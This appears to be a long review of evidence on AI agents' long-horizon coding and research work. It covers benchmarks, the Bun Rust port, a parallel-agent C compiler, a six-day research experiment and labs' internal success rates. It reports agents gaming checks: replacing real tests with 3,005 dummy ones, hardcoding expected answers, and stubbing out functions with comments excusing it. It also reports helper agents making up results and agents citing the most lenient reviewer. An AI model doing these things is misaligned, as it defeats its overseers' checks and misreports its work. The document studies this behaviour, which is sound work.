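| The program didn't work | 42% | Code for a graphics processor ran on the default input but crashed on others |
| The agent ran out of time | 31% | A programming tool passed only 43% of its main tests when the three-hour limit ended the run |
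| The agent cheated | 15% | A compiler printed the expected answers to the visible tests |
| The agent stopped too early | 8% | An agent submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests |
| The agent checked its work badly | 4% | An agent's own tests all passed, but they also accepted invalid programs |

These percentages are rough, because only one model sorted the failures and the ten tasks include none of the product copies. GPT-5.5 also found a gap in the agent's testing in 524 of the 526 runs. This count is less informative than it looks, because better testing would expose the fault in almost any failed program.

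The time limits were short compared with the work. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task, and nobody told them the limit. But some agents wasted much of their time, including one that repeated the same command 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 42% for the runs with the least repetition and 3% for those with the most, though hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failures.

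The agent took at least one step toward cheating in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, and submitted work that contained a cheat in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, so that at least 3,000 tests pass and none fail. After about 25 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the job was infeasible and wrote a script to replace the real tests with 3,005 dummy ones just before the verifier ran. The verifier detected this and the 131 other submitted cheats that Desai and colleagues identified. Their search would have missed cheats that left no trace, so the true rate of cheating may be higher. Cheating used between 5% and 45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task required.

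### How far agents get before they fail

A pass rate treats an agent that almost finishes the same as one that fails at the first step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, therefore divide each of their 46 tasks into parts and calculate a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each r is the agent's score on one part, from 0 to 1, and each w is that part's weight. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted parts and half of the fifth scores 0.9. It still fails the task, because Li and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent scores at least 0.95.

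Each of the 17 models had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 90 minutes. Of the 782 runs, 50 solved the task, 241 scored below 0.05 and the other 491 fell in between. Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as solved the task. xAI's Grok 4.5 did best, solving 28% of the tasks with an average score of 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%.

The time limit ended 79% of the failed runs. Longer limits might have helped, but most of these agents were far from finished. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. In 14 other runs, the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75. Seven models did this on the same task, each with about 20 minutes left.

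*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also scores partial progress. Its 20 tasks would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, or about two working days. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 tied for the highest pass rate, at only 16.7% of attempts. Opus 4.6 spent an average of 18 minutes on each task and met about half of the requirements. In 22% of its runs, it broke something that had worked before.

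Feng and colleagues then showed the agent its test results and let it revise its work. After two revisions, Opus 4.6 passed 55% of the tasks. With three separate attempts and no feedback, it solved only 25% of the tasks at least once, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. A plan from a human expert, without any code, raised the pass rate of a single attempt to 58%. When the agent could also ask a person for help up to three times, the rate was 62%.

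Opus 4.6 could therefore write much of the code these tasks required, but it often failed to identify problems in its work or find a good approach to the job. However, the feedback came from the same tests that determined the score, and few real projects have tests that cover everything the customer wants.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time per task | Time for the agent | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
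| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | over 1,000 minutes on average, estimated | 9 to 30 minutes used on average, depending on the model | 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40 to 400 hours, estimated | limit of 2 to 10 hours | under 30% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | not given | limit of 90 minutes | 28.3% (Grok 4.5) |

The human times are estimates, so they are less reliable than METR's measured times. Li and colleagues describe their tasks' length only by how long agents run.

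All three groups also looked for tasks that agents would find hard. Feng and colleagues began with 958 university programming assignments, found that Codex did most of them well, and removed those. Li and colleagues adjusted their tasks until DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, struggled with them. Because the tasks were selected this way, a 17% pass rate on the remaining tasks doesn't mean that agents fail at five out of six two-day jobs.

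None of the three papers includes GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench includes no Claude models. At the pace METR has measured, the best agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

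Sumner wanted to get rid of Bun's many memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to specify when the program frees each piece of memory. If the program never frees it, memory use keeps growing, and if it frees it too early or twice, the program can crash. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that would use memory after freeing it, except in sections that the programmer marks as unsafe.

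Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the program's design and behavior. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then studied every data structure to determine how long the program needed each piece of memory, and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to use. After reading both documents, Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

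The project used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that distribute work among many agents. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. At peak, 64 agents worked at once on four copies of the project.

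According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first draft in about two days, but none of it worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents by component.

Once the program compiled and ran, the agents started getting its tests to pass. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked with the Rust version too. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14, the program passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged it. On one Linux system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

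Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the first large run, the agents were undoing each other's work with commands that affected every agent's files, so he banned those commands. Later, while trying to make the program compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and personally compared much of the new code with the old.

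The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's time. It used nearly 79 billion tokens, about 2,900 times as many as the average SWE-Marathon run. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year, and says the Bun team would never have spent that long on it.

By July 8, the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced and the full test suite had not caught. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished program, so the file was never added. As a result, for some projects, Bun stopped updating web pages correctly when a programmer changed the code. In another case, an agent had used 64 as a temporary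 value where the original program had 2,048. That reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

After the merge, an AI security tool reviewed the code 11 times. Automatic tests with unusual inputs led to about 15 more proposed fixes. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. About 4% of the Rust code is still marked unsafe, which means the compiler can't guarantee that it handles memory correctly.

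Most of this evidence comes from an employee of Anthropic, which sells the model, and the new Bun was still available only as a preview on July 8. But Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and users hardly noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, checked his copy of Claude Code on July 19 and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

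Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that started from scratch, whereas the Bun agents had an existing program to translate, and that had less supervision. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions for a processor. In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

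No agent was in charge. Each agent started with an empty context window, read the notes that earlier agents had left, and chose a task. It then created a small file to show the others that the task was taken. When it finished, a new agent took its place.

Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received, because without nearly perfect tests the agents would have solved the wrong problem. Toward the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

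The kernel was harder to divide among the agents than a test suite, where each agent could work on a different failing test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. To solve this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

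The finished compiler has serious weaknesses. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it compiles are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing functionality.

SWE-Marathon includes a nearly identical project, in which agents write a C compiler in Rust and pass only if it handles all of the roughly 900 test programs correctly. With a 99% pass rate, Carlini's compiler would fail about nine of them and score zero, like the one that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. Some of the contrast between failed benchmark runs and successful builds therefore comes from the scoring. A compiler that is 99% correct is useless for some purposes, but producing one in two weeks is still remarkable.

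### Why these builds worked

The compiler cost $20,000 and the Bun port $165,000, while the most expensive SWE-Marathon runs cost hundreds of dollars. More money alone would not have been enough to solve the benchmark tasks, since many agents ran out of time without getting close to a solution.

The agents porting Bun also had good ways to find errors, since they could read the old program line by line and run its tests as often as they liked. Many benchmark tasks also involve copying an existing program, but agents can't see the tests that decide the score. The jump from 17% to 55% on LongCLI-Bench suggests that seeing test results makes a large difference.

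The engineer with the slow exports had no such guide, because a faithful translation of the old code would also have failed on the first of the month. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, reviewed Carlini's project. Willison (2026), summarizing the review, reports that rewriting and translating programs is becoming work for AI, while design matters more.

Both projects could also be split up among agents. Agents could translate Bun's 1,448 files largely independently because the old program already defined how they fit together. The compiler agents got stuck as soon as they all had to work on one problem, until a person found a way to divide it. The copy of Slack is harder to divide at the start because the method for keeping messages in order affects all three servers.

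Human guidance made a large difference in both cases. Sumner had worked on Bun for five years and recognized at once that a program full of empty functions was not progress, even if it compiled. Carlini intervened less in the coding, but he noticed what kept going wrong and built tests to prevent it. The two builds are strong evidence of what an expert can do with many agents, but weaker evidence that agents could manage such a project alone, as SWE-Marathon requires.

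Finally, people are more likely to write about projects that succeed. The blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes a comment Sumner made on May 5, in the first days of the port, when he saw "a very high chance" that he would throw all the code away. If he had, there might have been no detailed account of the port, and few people would know how many agents it used or how much it cost. Carlini does report failures by earlier Claude models on the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program. Other companies may have abandoned similar projects without telling anyone, so these two successes can't show how often such builds work.

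## Open-ended research questions given to agents for six days

The agents that ported Bun could run its tests to see how much work was left. Researchers seldom have such tests, because nobody knows the answer yet and part of their job is to decide what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two such questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked experts to judge the agents' papers.

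### Questions from unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research, like RE-Bench, are scored automatically, so they only cover questions whose answers a program can check. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers by a system called the AI Scientist-v2 passed peer review at a 2025 workshop. But reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

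Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the paper's findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for GPUs. It worked in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that runs models from different developers, and had a computer with full internet access. It could start other agents to help and check its remaining time and money at any point. Its instructions were to have its drafts reviewed by another agent, which saw only the finished paper, and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

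### What the agents built

One question came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Language models have stable habits, such as wordiness, which researchers collectively call a persona. The team wanted to know whether a persona can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to propose a method, find out whether the traits could be adjusted independently, and test at least one effect on a behavior it had not trained the model to show.

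The agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. The first method quickly produced some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had aimed to show that the traits carried over to untrained behaviors, but gave up that claim when an early test found no effect. It then used much more computing power to confirm the negative result on several larger models. When its AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments, the agent compared its method with a rival one on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. It used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which also failed.

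The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For example, it can read the records of patients whose diagnoses are known and predict the diagnoses of new patients, without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The alarm could not use the correct answers for the new cases, and it had to exploit something specific to models like TabPFN.

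This agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. According to the paper, an alarm can't detect a change in the link between records and diagnoses if the records look the same as before. This is true almost by definition, because without the correct diagnoses there is nothing to detect. The agent also claimed that looking inside the model gave no advantage over methods that work with any model.

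The agent offered a simpler alarm based only on the model's predictions. On artificial data it beat two existing methods, scoring 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1. On real data it scored only 0.60, and the agent did not compare it with the existing methods there.

### Two rejections

The lead authors of the original papers wrote the reviews and scored the agents' work on the usual conference scales.

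| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent appeared to have picked its five main traits by hand, and its training dataset was small, with little justification for what it covered. Viet Nguyen wrote that the TabPFN agent had made "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to the claim that nothing could work. Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read, although Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected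 them without a review.

The reviewers were more impressed with the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction before seeing the results, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents did not cheat either, unlike many of those on RE-Bench and SWE-Marathon. They gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. Five times, a helper agent misreported or made up a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

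### Good ideas, weak tests

Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the tests failed.

A small test can miss a real effect. Suppose two of an agent's six ideas would work, but its tests are so small that they detect a working idea only 30% of the time. If the agent drops every idea that fails one test, it has a 49% chance (0.7²) of dropping both good ones, and it may then conclude that the problem has no solution. The agents always started with their most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas after one failed test left them with their least interesting one.

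The agents also made poor use of criticism. In more than a dozen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human experts made later. For example, it pointed out that six failed attempts don't prove an approach is useless. But it listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims. They also cited the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools in their final reports, although the others were much more critical.

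The agents could have started again by giving a new agent the original question without any record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. They also had money left, since the persona agent had spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

### The run with GPT-5.6 Sol

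OpenClaw might have partly caused these results. A bug in the way it handled Anthropic's models forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a script sent it a new review of its paper and made it continue.

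This agent had the opposite problem, spending its $3,000 budget in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out different ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and the paper contributed nothing new. But the agent did find and use a real dataset with a shift in it, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed.

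The rerun makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the results, because another model made similar mistakes in a different scaffold. But it was only one run, and the researchers spent less time adapting Codex to the task than they spent on OpenClaw.

### What two papers can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at this kind of research. The reviewers were coauthors of the study who knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions to the agents'. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly into a superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The research team has published the reviews so that others can check them. The reviewing agent raised similar objections, which is some reassurance that the problems were real.

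The lack of a human comparison is a more serious limitation. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave the same questions to other researchers for six days. A skilled researcher who was new to TabPFN might also have failed to write a good paper in that time. The study therefore shows that the agents' work was worse than experts would accept from a finished project, but not that a person would have done better in six days.

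Lack of time is a poor explanation for what the agents did. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches on the first day and tried no new ones in the following days. The task may have contributed, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not just report that it had found no answer.

The same research group had earlier used a similar setup, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without human help. This suggests that the agents don't struggle with long projects in general. Unlike open-ended research, building an app doesn't require deciding whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak.

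In practice, a researcher would probably check on an agent before six days had passed. Someone reading the TabPFN agent's log on the second morning could have told it to repeat its tests on better data. The study doesn't show how much such advice would help, but Sumner gave similar corrections to the agents that ported Bun.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers newer models and includes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. To design a good test, a model must decide which ability matters and whether a high score would demonstrate it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments.

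According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, but METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

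The summary gives no scores for either task, so the size of the gap between models and people is unclear. It is also unclear how many designs METR's staff judged and whether they knew AI had written them. Even so, this task avoids one weakness of the NeurIPS experiment, whose reviewers had already answered the question in their own way. METR's staff could use any good test a model came up with.

### Why judgment might lag behind coding

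Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass a verifier. This could explain why the same agents are good at engineering and poor at research. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that developers now trained all major general-purpose models this way, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25% during the year.

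Research provides much less feedback to learn from than short coding tasks do. If a developer ran 1,000 copies of a model on coding tasks that take ten minutes each, plus a minute for the tests, it would get about 130,000 scored attempts a day. The same copies working on six-day research projects would produce only 1,000 papers in six days. If an expert needed a day to review each paper, the developer would have to pay for 1,000 days of expert work.

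A paper's score is also harder to learn from than a failed code test, which can often be traced to a few lines. A research project involves thousands of steps, and you can't tell from a score of 1 out of 6 that the agent's worst mistake was dropping a good idea on the first afternoon.

The explanation fits the pattern in the NeurIPS experiment. The agents did well at repairing GPU machines, where they could see immediately whether a fix had worked, but badly at deciding when they had enough evidence. If the engineer with the slow exports hadn't called the customer, she might also have waited until the first of the next month to learn that a faster export hadn't helped.

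Slow feedback can't explain everything, however. Both agents exceeded their page limit, even though a program can count pages instantly. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions as the scaffold condensed their context. Neither study has tested the slow-feedback explanation directly, which would require training two versions of a model that differ only in how much feedback they get on research decisions.

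### Signs that judgment is improving

The strongest objection to this explanation is that models' judgment is improving too, and that researchers have tested it on very few tasks. On METR's test-design task, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year. The NeurIPS experiment used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both now have successors. It left out Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. In trial runs with less reasoning, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers.

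*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) provides similar evidence from political economy. In late November, Hall and Myers reported that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention an analysis posted on X, according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR's results and would need much stronger support than a social media post.

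Hall and Myers found almost the opposite weakness to the one in the NeurIPS experiment, where the agents had good initial ideas but designed poor tests for them. The difference may come from the field or the models, or it may be easier to design a good study on paper than to run one for days and decide after each disappointing result whether to continue. "Judgment" probably covers several abilities that improve at different rates, so a high score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

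Developers might also be able to provide faster feedback by using AI reviewers. If these reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use their scores in reinforcement learning, much as they now use test suites. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility because the reviewing agent rejected every draft, as the human experts later did. But all those drafts were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To test whether the agent can recognize good research, someone would also have to give it papers that deserve to be accepted.

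## What the laboratories record about their own research tasks

Researchers at AI companies give agents far more work every day than two conference papers cover. OpenAI published success rates for this work in September and November 2026, and Google has published similar figures once. Anthropic estimates how much of its research its Claude models lead.

### How OpenAI scores the work

OpenAI takes these tasks from records of sessions in which its researchers asked a coding agent for something they needed, rather than designing them as tests. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether the work had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point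 based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These records avoid a weakness of most benchmarks, because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to score. But leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back some of the same bias. Suppose an agent clearly completes 40 of 100 requests and clearly fails 40, and nobody can tell how the other 20 turned out. OpenAI's method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Vague requests are probably the hardest to classify, so the published figures may mostly cover clearer requests. The human times are also estimates.

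### Success rates from March to October

In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate had doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on longer ones.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, but they still failed more often than they succeeded in both groups.

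The September report covered January to July and counted a task as successful even if a researcher had intervened to help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so they don't continue the earlier series. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI had also updated its method. The November report adds success rates for different types of work and more information on what researchers still do themselves.

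Researchers' use of agents grew quickly between the two reports. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. In August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure has risen to 5.7, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the November report.

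### Good at watching, worse at building

Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, the Russian summary and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some categories are broader than others, and they may overlap.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
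| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run watches the error rate and other readings it is given and reports any problems. It changes little or nothing, whereas launching a run requires getting many settings right beforehand.

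A 25% success rate on inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, is surprising because agents write excellent GPU programs on RE-Bench. Much of the difference probably arises because code for a live service has to work with the systems around it, in addition to being correct and fast like a benchmark program.

Agents also did poorly at building training and testing environments. An environment usually needs a verifier, so whoever builds it has to decide what counts as success. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design tests of AI systems.

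OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also have to supervise agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stages of training a model, said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed some ideas with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another doubted that people would remain better at picking ideas for long.

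The September report suggests a similar division of work. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents wrote, but agents had taken over much of the technical support. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

### The gap to METR's horizons

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October figures gives a rough comparison with the benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.

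GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's suite. With that horizon and the slope that best fits METR's models, an agent should succeed on 91% of 2.8-hour tasks and 84% of 5.7-hour tasks. OpenAI's researchers presumably used models of about this strength in October, but their agents succeeded only about half as often as those rates predict. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks was about one-eighteenth as long as on METR's.

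In September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to a task of three working days gives a success rate of about 17%, so the claim is plausible only if "under human direction" includes a lot of help or many failed attempts.

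### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam concludes from gaps like this that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes on Google's. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. The Google data, which Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model, cover only one period.

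He then uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizons METR's tests would show for such models. These are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The size of the gap depends on the benchmark figure he uses, and he had to estimate the 80% horizons because METR had not measured them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, based on METR's tests. That is about 12 times as long as 16 minutes. This ratio is probably too low because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers used in October, but the figure of 33 assumes that a trend continues.

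Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests is reasonable, but its effect depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose a fifth of all requests would have failed whoever worked on them. The 46% and 35% would then correspond to success rates of 57.5% and about 44% on the requests that somebody could have completed. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. (The 16 minutes comes from the unadjusted October curve and happens to match Naam's adjusted figure.) Both horizons would still be far below METR's.

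The human times may differ more. METR's testers were new to their tasks, and newcomers to a codebase are much slower than the people who maintain it. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. At that upper limit, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would count as 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. But the engineer with the slow exports was only twice as fast as the contractor, and a factor of two would leave a gap of more than 16-fold. OpenAI's September report also refers only to the time "a human" would take, and if the estimates were for a typical programmer, the correction would be even smaller.

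Another possible reason for the gap is that people interrupt agents while they are running. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Code records are not directly comparable with METR's horizons. METR tests what a model can do without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. An agent that a researcher redirects after ten minutes might have finished the job without help.

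### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends partly on which tasks people gave the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. In a hypothetical example, success between March and October rises from 30% to 65% on clear requests and from 5% to 25% on vague ones. If the share of clear requests falls from three quarters to half over the same period, overall success rises from 24% to 45%. If the share stays at three quarters, overall success rises to 55%.

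The mix of tasks could also have changed in the agents' favor. The September report shows that technical help and the monitoring of runs, the two types of work in which agents succeed most often, grew notably between January and August. If this trend continued into the autumn, the measured rise in success would be larger than the agents' actual improvement.

The shape of the curve matters as much. The table shows what OpenAI's figures imply if the March and October curves have different slopes, and if they have the same slope.

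| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| One shared slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 7 min | 28 min |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam found, while the 50% horizon doubles every five months. With a shared slope, both horizons double about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the pace in METR's November report. METR found that a shared slope predicted results better on its own tasks, though that may not hold for OpenAI's.

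Both versions use only two success rates per month, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Naam had more detailed monthly charts, so the slower growth he found at 80% may well be real. If so, agents are getting better at long tasks but still sometimes fail short ones. That matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it doesn't show that progress on real research tasks is slow in general.

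The evidence therefore supports Naam's claim that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks that agents can complete by themselves inside an AI company. A 33-fold gap is near the high end of what the evidence supports.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI does, but doesn't sort tasks by length. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it.

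Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of that work, but was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude led, not the share of tasks it would complete successfully if asked. This share can also grow because agents make some kinds of work easier, so teams do more of it. If a team does 100 units of work and Claude leads ten of them, its share is 10%. If the team then triples the work Claude leads to 30 units and keeps the other 90 the same, the share rises to 25%, even though Claude's abilities haven't changed. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

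### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

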